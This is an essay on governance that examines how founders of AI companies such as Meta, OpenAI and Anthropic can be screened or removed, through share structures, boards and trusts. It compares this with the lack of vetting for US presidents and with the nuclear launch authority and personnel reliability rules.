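Mark Zuckerberg is the founder, chairman and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by a network of responsible investors, puts his share of the votes at more than 61 percent. By the simple formula, 61 percent of the votes corresponds to 13.5 percent of the company. That stake is much smaller than Musk's, but it still gives him a quite safe majority.

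At Meta's annual meeting in May, shares with ten votes each made up about 16 percent of the shares present or represented but carried 66 percent of the votes (Meta, 2026).

The shareholder proposal asked Meta to move to one vote per share, for example over seven years. Zuckerberg can defeat any such proposal alone. Illinois's state treasurer, Frerichs (2026), urged shareholders to support a more modest proposal, under which Meta would publish vote results separately for each class of shares. Combined totals can hide that most outside shareholders voted against the founder. Separate results wouldn't change who wins, but they would make it harder to present that opposition as general support.

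Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, have together held slightly more than half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, helped by a third class of shares that carries no votes. But the chief executive is Sundar Pichai, a hired manager who rose through the company, and the founders and the board could require him to take any assessment they chose. Neither founder has a majority alone, so one who wanted to return as chief executive would need the support of the other or of many outside shareholders. This limits each founder's power, but only weakly if the two agree.

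Multiple share classes are still spreading among AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's planned listing involves five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale.

A majority of the votes doesn't protect a founder whose company is running out of money. Adam Neumann controlled the office-rental company WeWork through shares with extra votes, but he resigned as chief executive in September 2019 after its plan to go public collapsed. WeWork was losing money quickly, so the investors who could keep it in business could set terms. AI companies spend enormous sums, so their investors may sometimes have the same leverage, though they will have less over a company that has just raised $85.7 billion.

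### The case for founder control

Few specialists in corporate governance defend dual-class shares. Their usual objection is that these shares separate votes from ownership. An owner who cuts his stake from 51 percent to 25 percent but keeps control bears less of the cost of bad decisions, and may start to waste other people's money. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, think the specialists have misread the classic works in their field.

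Critics often trace this worry to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. But Sonnenfeld and Tian argue that Berle and Means were worried about companies with so many small shareholders that none could supervise the managers. A hired executive with no stock could then run the company as if it were his own. A controlling owner solves that problem because he has a great deal at stake and watches the managers.

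This argument works well for Alphabet, where the founders can monitor Pichai. It works much less well for SpaceX or Meta, where the controlling owner is also the chief executive and would have to monitor himself. The hired executive Berle and Means described at least had to worry that the scattered shareholders might organise or that someone might buy them out.

Sonnenfeld and Tian also stress how much an exceptional individual can achieve without interference, citing Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and Michael Dell at Dell, as well as Page and Brin. Shareholders might have stopped some of their slower projects. But Mukunda's point about unfiltered leaders applies here too, because rules that prevent interference protect exceptionally good and exceptionally bad leaders equally. A list of famous successes also leaves out the companies that founders ruined when no one could remove them.

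Evidence on returns gives the defenders some support. Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida who keeps detailed records of US listings, has found that dual-class companies did somewhat better on average in their first three years than single-class companies. The advantage may not last. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that investors at first value dual-class companies more highly than similar single-class ones, but that this premium fades within about six to nine years. That fits the pension funds' request for a seven-year limit fairly well. But returns measure only what shareholders earned and leave out any harm to other people, which is the main worry with powerful AI.

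For AI, the more important defence is that a founder with secure control can put safety ahead of profit. Google's founders made a version of this argument when they took the company public in 2004. In a letter to investors, Page wrote that the share structure would let them plan for the long term, and that they were willing to forgo some short-term gains to do good things for the world. If an AI company wanted to delay a profitable model because it had failed a safety test, shareholders who could replace the chief executive might not allow it, but a founder with most of the votes could go ahead with the delay over other shareholders' objections.

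This could matter a lot, and critics of dual-class shares tend to overlook it. Broughman and Wansley describe founders as cautious, which makes it more plausible, but that caution concerns the founder's own company and fortune. A founder who is very careful to avoid bankruptcy could still be careless about harming strangers. Large pension funds have a financial reason to care about the strangers as well, because a disaster caused by one AI company would damage their other investments.

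A founder with secure control can also pursue what he wants over investors' objections. In 2022, some Meta investors publicly complained about the billions Zuckerberg was spending on virtual reality, and he kept spending. The same voting control would let a founder delay a dangerous model or release it early. Founder control therefore makes safety depend more on the founder's character, which strengthens the case for screening him, but it also removes the means of doing so.

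A founder who sincerely wants to shield safety decisions from shareholders doesn't have to keep the deciding votes. The company could give those votes to people who neither own its shares nor work for it. They could then dismiss the founder too.

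## Boards and trusts with the power to dismiss a founder

At OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, a body with a public mission chooses most or all of the directors. If such a body can in practice dismiss a founder, then someone can enforce screening even at the top of an AI company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, in November 2023, but agreed to take him back four days later.

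### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015. When it needed more money than donors would give, it created a commercial subsidiary, but the charity's board kept control and advised investors to treat their money as something like a donation. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, by majority vote. He had no special shares with which to overrule them, so formally he was about as easy to remove as a hired manager.

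In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. The chief executive Sam Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

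Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and Reuters reported that some investors were looking into suing. Talks over the weekend failed. The directors approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, but he declined. On Sunday night they hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there.

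On Monday, OpenAI's staff began signing a letter in which they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The board agreed to reinstate Altman late on Tuesday. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Only D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

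### What the directors had to go on

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. It concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board and apologised for how he had handled a dispute with a former director who he believed was harming the company.

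On a podcast that May, Toner alleged that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, including his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Taylor, by then the chairman, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues, and pointed to the review's conclusions.

More came out through a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, alleged that its leaders had abandoned the charitable purpose he had paid for. He also controls a competitor, xAI. In a sworn deposition for *Musk v. OpenAI* in October 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors. In it he alleged that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever had considered seeking Altman's removal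 for at least a year. But he testified that much of the material came from one colleague, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, and that the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the New Yorker, based partly on Sutskever's memos and on interviews with people who had worked with Altman, several of whom questioned his honesty. They also reported that WilmerHale had given its findings orally and never written a report. Altman told them that some of the criticism reflected his tendency to avoid conflict, especially earlier in his career. At the trial he testified that he was honest and trustworthy. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had brought his claims too late, so the verdict did not resolve his complaint or the earlier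 dispute about Altman's candour.

OpenAI's directors had accounts from senior colleagues who had worked with Altman for years, which is the kind of evidence *What is malevolence?* suggests gathering. They had far more to go on than a Californian psychologist learns about a recruit in one interview, but their evidence still didn't produce a finding that others accepted. The directors had no written standard for how candid a chief executive must be, and no independent investigator had checked the allegations before they acted. The people who later commissioned the review had joined a board that had just taken Altman back. None of this evidence measures a personality trait, and colleagues can stop trusting a chief executive for many reasons unrelated to dark traits.

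### Why the dismissal did not hold

No court overturned the directors' decision, and the review confirmed that they had the authority to make it. They could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't stop the employees, on whom the company mostly depended, from leaving. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so employees could join a competitor, and Microsoft had the computers, the money and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they might have kept legal control of a company with hardly any employees.

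The number of signatures does not reliably show what employees thought of Altman's character. Many were clearly loyal to him, but they were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that sale would probably have collapsed if he had not returned. Signing also became easier as others signed. An employee who privately agreed with the directors had little to gain by refusing, because the laboratory would be a poor place to work if nine tenths of its staff left.

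Popularity with staff isn't always enough to get a founder reinstated. When Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017, more than a thousand employees signed a petition to bring him back, but it failed. Major investors had demanded his resignation, and no rival had offered to hire the petitioners as a group. At OpenAI, the biggest investor sided with the staff.

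Poor preparation may also explain the outcome. The directors issued a vague statement, surprised Microsoft, their main partner, and appointed Murati interim chief executive. She then signed the letter calling for Altman's return. A board with documented findings, a committed successor and Microsoft's agreement might well have kept him out. But arranging those things means telling more people, any of whom could warn the chief executive. Toner said the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

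A dismissed founder may be able to take employees along to another company, which a missile officer who loses certification can't do. The fourth condition, that a removal is binding, therefore depends on a founder's staff, investors and suppliers as well as on the charter. Enough of them have to accept the decision, or at least have no better alternative.

### OpenAI's foundation and the California agreement

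In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised again and turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 percent of the new corporation. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors.

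The memorandum also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to require changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The power to halt a release is a check on the chief executive. Under OpenAI's internal rules, a group of staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates otherwise decides whether it is safe enough to release.

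On paper the foundation's position is stronger than the old board's, because a state official can now hold the company to the agreement. Its main weakness is that many of its directors also sit on the company's board. If the company's directors were too close to Altman to dismiss him, the foundation could replace them, but many of its own directors would be voting to replace themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who spoke to Stokel-Walker, prefers the settlement to earlier proposals that would have left the charity mostly handing out grants. But she said that for directors who sit on both boards, it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

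OpenAI has slightly reduced the overlap between its foundation's board and its company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. They can warn of a problem, but they can't outvote the colleagues who sit on both boards.

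The agreement may also change. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify it. This is speculation, but investors helped undo the 2023 dismissal, and a company preparing to list its shares has strong reason to listen to them.

### Anthropic's trust

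Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it says this legal form makes directors answerable only to stockholders. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means that the trustees manage it to achieve a goal and not for the benefit of particular people. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions by the company.

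Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes two special shares with no economic value. The trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove the majority of directors, currently four of seven. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute that percentage, so the formula for ten-vote shares doesn't apply. The founders would keep it even if they sold almost all their stock.

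The trust has less control over one of its four seats, which belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the matter to a vote of Anthropic's staff. The source is 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's report on the filing.

| Seats on the board | Who fills them | Who else can affect the result |
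|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | Nobody, in the ordinary course |
| 1, the "designated" seat | The trust | Staff, if the nominating committee objects |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Public shareholders, if the founders cannot agree |

If the trustees concluded that Anthropic's chief executive was unfit, they couldn't dismiss him themselves, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace those who disagreed. If the three directors elected by the founders opposed the dismissal, all four of the trust's directors would have to support it. The director in the designated seat, whom the staff might choose, would then have the deciding vote.

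Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and staff together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 and prevailed by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a vote. That could be useful if the trustees were acting badly and the staff could see it. It would be much less useful against a dangerous but well-liked chief executive.

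An empty seat can remove the trust's majority. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, according to a post by Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. In October trust appointees were still only three of the six directors in office, according to an analysis of the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That version of the charter let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own job.

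The founders' share differs from Musk's position at SpaceX in that no single person controls it. At least four of the seven founders have to agree on how to vote it. If they can't, its votes follow the split among public shareholders, as Lichtenberg explains. A founder whose conduct alarmed the others could lose their support, and they have known him longer than any trustee has. The arrangement offers less protection if the founders share blind spots, and two of the seven, Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister.

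The trust has no expiry date, but the founders may give up their control ten years after the listing, and they lose it if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days. Once their control ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats coming up each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

### The vote that could end the trust

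Shareholders can abolish the trust, but the threshold appears to be very high. 凤凰网 puts it at 85 percent of ordinary shareholders, and adds that the trust can also choose to withdraw if the board approves. The Fortune report says only that a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust. The academic paper it covers treats this right as the key difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's, and favors Anthropic's.

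The founders could come close to blocking such a vote by themselves. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of the company. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders own about 1.7 billion, or 10 percent. If the vote counts every share with a financial stake equally, they would need support from holders of only about another 5 percent to preserve the trust. Their voting power will shrink over time, since each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake.

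An outside campaign to abolish the trust therefore seems almost certain to fail unless the founders also want to abolish it. Abolishing it with the trustees' consent is easier, which makes the choice of trustees more important.

### Whether the trustees are independent

Trustees own no part of Anthropic, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time, according to the company's announcement that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them. The other trustees in October were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have established careers elsewhere and don't need Anthropic's approval, and a public resignation by any of them would embarrass the company. OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 were much less well known, which may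 have made it easier for staff and investors to dismiss their judgement.

The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors, though "in consultation with the company". Such a group can stay independent for decades or keep picking people the company finds agreeable, and an outsider would have trouble telling which, because the consultation is private.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). This doesn't suggest that he did anything improper as a trustee. But if trustees can go on to executive jobs, a future one might hesitate to antagonise the people who award those jobs. Making former trustees wait two years before working for Anthropic would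 solve most of this problem with few drawbacks.

The company also has some influence over the trust's choices for the board. Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the trust fills most of the seats, and it has used the exemption that comes with that status to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, on the nominating committee. She therefore has a say in whether the trust's choice for the designated seat goes to a staff vote.

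Anthropic was slow to disclose how its trust works. Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Earlier that month, loops had called on the company to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can choose. The company has since disclosed some of this information in its prospectus.

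The trust has used its power to appoint directors. In April, for example, Anthropic announced that the trust had chosen Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust has never publicly tried to remove a chief executive, so nobody knows whether its authority would survive the kind of pressure that OpenAI's board faced. Anthropic's staff, like OpenAI's, could quickly find work elsewhere.

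### What these bodies could do about character

Neither the foundation nor the trust has published a standard of character for the chief executive, but they could write one. The foundation could refuse to appoint directors who wouldn't enforce it, and the trust could do the same for the seats it fills. US disability law would complicate an assessment that looked for mental conditions, because an employer must show that a medical examination of a current employee is job-related and necessary for the business. Investigating the chief executive's conduct and interviewing current and former colleagues would avoid most of that difficulty.

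A standard agreed in advance might also make a dismissal harder to reverse. If OpenAI's directors could have cited a written rule, an outside investigator's findings and a procedure Altman had accepted when he took the job, the staff would have had more to consider than a brief statement about his candour. Some would still have signed the letter, since the money and Microsoft's offer would have been the same.

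The best opportunity for either body to assess a leader will come when a founder leaves, because a successor has to ask for the job and won't yet have a loyal staff. Anthropic's trust should outlast the founders' control, so it is better suited to assessing a future chief executive than to confronting the present one.

OpenAI's safety committee can stop a dangerous release without judging the character of the person who wanted it. But that person's character still matters, because committee members rely on the company's staff and executives to tell them what a model can do. A leader willing to mislead a board could also mislead the committee.

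All of these arrangements depend on the people who hold the power to refuse. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". That risk is easier to reduce with trustees than with a founder. Existing trustees can turn down a candidate for a vacant seat, and few employees would threaten to resign over it, so the trustees could ask every new member to take the kind of assessment that no one can impose on Musk.

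## Why the United States does not vet its president

Trustees can largely decide what to ask of a new trustee, but the US government has no such freedom with its president. About 4.2 million people held American security clearances in October 2019, but the president doesn't need one, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Security Clearance Process* (2023). Neither do the vice president, members of Congress or Supreme Court justices. By tradition, the government treats these officials as trustworthy because they hold these posts.

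### A closed list of qualifications

Article II of the Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and a US resident for 14 years. Later amendments bar anyone who has already won two terms, and some people who joined an insurrection after swearing to support the Constitution. The Senate can also bar an official it has convicted in an impeachment trial. Two Supreme Court cases about seats in Congress suggest that the courts would strike down a law adding a security clearance or a psychological evaluation to these requirements.

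In 1966 the voters of Harlem re-elected Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a congressman whom a House committee had accused of misusing travel money and arranging improper salary payments to his wife. The House voted 307 to 116 not to seat him. The Constitution makes each chamber the judge of its members' qualifications, and the House took this to include their honesty. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), holding that the House could check only whether Powell met the Constitution's requirements for age, citizenship and residence.

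Chief Justice Earl Warren relied mostly on history. In the 1760s the British House of Commons repeatedly threw out John Wilkes, a critic of the government, and his voters kept sending him back. The framers of the Constitution knew the case, and at their convention they voted down a proposal to let Congress set further qualifications. James Madison warned that a legislature with that power could gradually subvert the Constitution. Warren also cited Alexander Hamilton's principle that the people should choose whom they please to govern them. The U.S. House could still expel a member for misconduct, but expulsion is a separate decision that takes a two-thirds vote.

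That left open whether the states could do what Congress couldn't. In 1992 Arkansas voters barred long-serving members of Congress from the ballot, though supporters could still write in their names. The Court struck this down five to four in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995). The majority reasoned that the states couldn't have kept a power to add qualifications for Congress, because Congress didn't exist until the Constitution created it. It also held that states couldn't get around the rule by keeping a candidate's name off the ballot. Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the Constitution sets only minimum requirements and doesn't forbid the people of a state to add more.

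Neither case was about the presidency, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on a law that added to Article II's list. Still, the reasoning applies fairly well to presidents. Congress would have an even weaker claim than the House had against Powell, since no clause makes Congress the judge of a president's qualifications. And a legislature that could set a fitness test for presidents could design it to exclude the candidate it least wanted. The Congressional Research Service treats the matter as settled and says that only a constitutional amendment could add a requirement such as a clearance.

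The states have a better argument, because Article II lets each legislature decide how to appoint its presidential electors, who cast the state's votes. In *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), the Supreme Court relied on that clause when it let states punish electors who break their pledges. But the justices warned in a footnote that a state might violate the Constitution if its conditions for appointing electors in effect imposed new requirements on candidates.

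In 2019 California passed a law that kept presidential candidates off its primary ballots unless they disclosed five years of tax returns. A federal judge blocked the law, partly because he thought it probably added a qualification for the presidency, and the state's supreme court then struck it down under California's own constitution. A state that can't require tax returns presumably can't require a psychologist's report either. An amendment to the U.S. Constitution would solve the legal problem, but any 13 states could block it.

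Congress has slightly more power to act once a president is in office. Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to do the job, and Congress can pass an ordinary law naming another body to take the cabinet's place. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, proposed such a commission in 2017 and again in 2020, with doctors among its members. This is probably the closest a statute could come to creating a gatekeeper. But the vice president would still have to agree, and a president who objected would return to power unless two thirds of both houses voted against it. The amendment also covers only inability to do the job, so it would not apply to a president who is callous but healthy.

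### The president's control of clearances

The president's exemption from vetting matters more because the president also controls the vetting system. In late 2016 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that works on nuclear and other catastrophic risks, pointed out that the system rests on executive orders, which a president can change at will. One order defines whom the system covers and leaves the president out. Another sets the standard for everyone else, which includes honesty, reliability and sound judgment. A screening scheme for leaders would use a similar standard.

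The Supreme Court supported this authority in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that refits nuclear submarines. He lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record, some of which he hadn't disclosed, and his past drinking problems. He appealed to a board that hears federal employees' complaints. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not second-guess the Navy's judgement. The majority wrote that the president's power over access to secrets comes from his role as commander in chief and would exist without any statute. But they left room for Congress to provide otherwise, so the case doesn't show that a president could defy a clear law on clearances.

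Congress has mostly let the president decide who may see classified information without a background investigation. The statute requires one for everyone "except as may be permitted by the President" (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Transitions*, 2024).

The best-known example from Donald Trump's first term concerns his son-in-law and adviser, Jared Kushner, who worked for about a year on an interim clearance before receiving a permanent top-secret one in May 2018. In February 2019, the New York Times reported that Trump had ordered his chief of staff, John Kelly, to grant it despite intelligence officials' concerns. According to the newspaper, Kelly recorded the order in an internal memo at the time, and the White House counsel, Donald McGahn, wrote another in which he listed the concerns and said he had advised against the clearance. Trump had told the Times a month earlier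 that he had no role in the matter. A spokesman for Kushner's lawyer said that officials had affirmed in 2018 that the clearance went through the regular process without pressure from anyone.

Even if the Times was right, Trump probably acted within his legal powers. The officials who examined Kushner could advise against clearing him, but they couldn't refuse if the president wanted him cleared.

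On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump did something similar for a whole group of staff. In his *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (Federal Register, 2025), he blamed the Biden administration for a backlog that kept new White House employees from working. According to *Presidential Action on Security Clearance for White House Employees* (Orpett, 2025), the White House counsel would draw up a list, and everyone on it would immediately get top-secret access for up to six months without a full investigation. ABC 17 News reported that Trump's transition team had contributed to the backlog by waiting about a month after the election to sign the agreements the FBI needed before it could start work.

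An agency's security staff can grant temporary access while an investigation continues, and this is not unusual. But this time the names came from the president's own lawyer. Perez, Cohen and Lillis reported for CNN that national security lawyers considered the move unusual, if not unprecedented. In 2019, the fastest 90% of top-secret clearances took 172 days on average, so a six-month pass would cover most of the time an ordinary investigation takes.

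The same day, Trump also revoked the clearances of 50 people who had signed a letter linking Hunter Biden's laptop to a Russian information operation, according to a commentary in Defense One (2025). In his order, he accused them of trying to influence the 2020 election. A president can therefore grant or deny people access regardless of whether investigators have cleared them. If a president introduced a personality test for senior officials by executive order, it would last only until that president or a later one wanted an exception.

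### The people who handle nuclear weapons

The military does screen people below the president for character, through the Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) lists submarine commanders, bomber pilots and missile crews, but also crane operators, many armed guards and the people who look after keys and codes. Clerks and cooks without access to the weapons are exempt.

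Before certifying a candidate, the responsible official checks that they are eligible for a clearance, reads their personnel file and interviews them in person. Medical staff review the candidate's health records. Candidates must also take drug tests, and some people who work on command systems face random polygraphs. Candidates need emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Warning signs include unpaid debts, binge drinking, a pattern of dishonesty, personality disorders and aggressive or antisocial behaviour.

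These checks continue for as long as the person does the job. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, supervisors watch for changes in between, and everyone in the program must report worrying behaviour in themselves or their colleagues. The certifying official can suspend someone without starting formal removal, and must remove anyone they no longer trust to be reliable, subject to a second official's review. People whose investigation is unfinished can start work on an interim certificate, but two of them may never work as a pair.

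The program mainly assesses reliability, so it would catch dark traits only if they led to misconduct or a diagnosis. But it does meet the four conditions that make screening effective. The manual places people who control or use the codes that authenticate nuclear orders in the stricter of its two categories. The president also uses such a code but is not covered, because the manual applies only to the Department of Defense.

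### One person's order

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Launch Authority* (2017) explains how a launch order would work. The president carries a card, nicknamed the biscuit, with a code that changes daily. To order a strike, the president calls the duty officer at the military's command centre, reads out the code and says which attack option to use. The duty officer confirms the caller's identity and passes the order to Strategic Command, which oversees the weapons. Launch crews could receive the order and carry it out within minutes. The president would normally discuss the decision with advisers, but nobody else has to approve it.

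This power, known as sole authority, rests more on policy and tradition than on any statute. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it to Harry Truman, who had little to do with planning the atomic bombings of Japan. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the directive to drop the bombs. Knight-Boyle thinks his small role was probably a major reason Truman took control of the weapons in August 1945. A policy paper adopted in 1948 formally gave the decision to the president, and the Defense Department reaffirmed this in 2024.

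The president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons was partly a safeguard, because it kept the decision away from generals. Speed later became the main justification. A Russian missile would take about half an hour to arrive, which leaves no time for a committee. That doesn't explain why one person should be able to launch a first strike, when there may be days to think. John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision and that history had given it to him. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the arrangement.

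### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to become a missile officer. He asked his instructors how he could know that an order to turn his launch key was lawful and came from a sane president.

The Air Force removed Hering from the course. According to Ron Rosenbaum's 2011 account in Slate, Hering told a board of inquiry that he thought his oath obliged him to carry out only lawful orders. The Air Force answered that the information was beyond his need to know. Hering said that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the service. He had been expecting a promotion to lieutenant colonel. He became a long-haul truck driver and later a Salvation Army counsellor,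 and he told Rosenbaum that he would ask the question again.

It was a reasonable question at the time. Richard Nixon was reportedly drinking heavily as the Watergate scandal worsened. His defense secretary, James Schlesinger, is said to have told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the president. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, recalls a night in an underground launch centre in Montana when the Pentagon sent a message telling him to prepare to fire. After hundreds of hours in simulators, he expected the launch order to follow, and for a moment he wondered about Nixon's state of mind.

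The Air Force had a serious reason for its position. Deterrence depends on enemies believing the crews will fire, and an officer who wanted proof of the president's sanity couldn't get it in the few minutes available. But this only rules out launch crews as a check on the president, so the check has to come from someone above them.

### Whether officers would refuse

The military's answer is that senior commanders would stop an unlawful order. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the transcript of a November 2017 hearing, has the fullest public discussion of this. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, told the senators that the military doesn't blindly follow orders. A nuclear strike has to meet the same legal tests as any other attack. It must be militarily necessary and distinguish military targets from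 civilians, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. If he had doubted an order, he would have said he had a question and wasn't ready to proceed. A senator asked what would happen then, and Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

According to Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, if the military woke the president to report incoming missiles, the president would decide alone how to respond and the system would carry out the order. But a president who ordered a strike in a rage, without such a warning, would need many people to cooperate, and they would ask questions first. Kurtz (2024), in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization*, makes a stronger version of this argument. Kurtz, who directs a nuclear studies department at an Air Force base, says that a president is in essence "asking" the military to start a nuclear war, because there is no button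 to press. He argues that if a president kept firing officers to find one who would obey, the news would spread quickly. He adds that there is virtually no evidence that an unfit president has ever tried to start such a war.

All of this makes a launch on a whim less likely, but officers can refuse an order only on legal grounds. Military lawyers vet the standard attack options in advance, so an order to carry out one of them would already look lawful. Officers also start by presuming that orders are legal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the laws of war are the only legal barrier to using nuclear weapons first. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the senators that Congress would have to authorise a war that the United States started. But he also said that if a commander resisted an order, the president could tell the defense secretary to insist, and then replace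 either of them. Kurtz's point about the record rests on the only 14 presidents who have had nuclear weapons, which is too few to tell us much about a rare event.

Kehler's evidence also partly supports Hering. Kehler said that as a young launch officer he had no way to know whether a target was legal and relied on the people above him.

Feaver said that a launch system with no people in it has been technically possible for decades, but that every generation of leaders has thought building one foolhardy. People who can hesitate are a weak check on a president. A leader whose orders went straight to AI systems would not face even that check, unless someone had designed the systems to refuse.

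### Whether voters are the proper judges

Senator Marco Rubio worried at the same hearing about officers who disobey any order they disagree with. He said that when Americans elect a president, they consider whether to trust that person with nuclear weapons. Many people would extend this argument to any kind of screening. Voters have the right to choose a leader with serious flaws, perhaps because they think the alternative is worse, and a psychologist who could overrule them would have more power than they do. Politicians already in office would probably appoint that psychologist. Some countries let an official body vet presidential candidates, which shows that it can be done but also gives critics examples of how it can go wrong.

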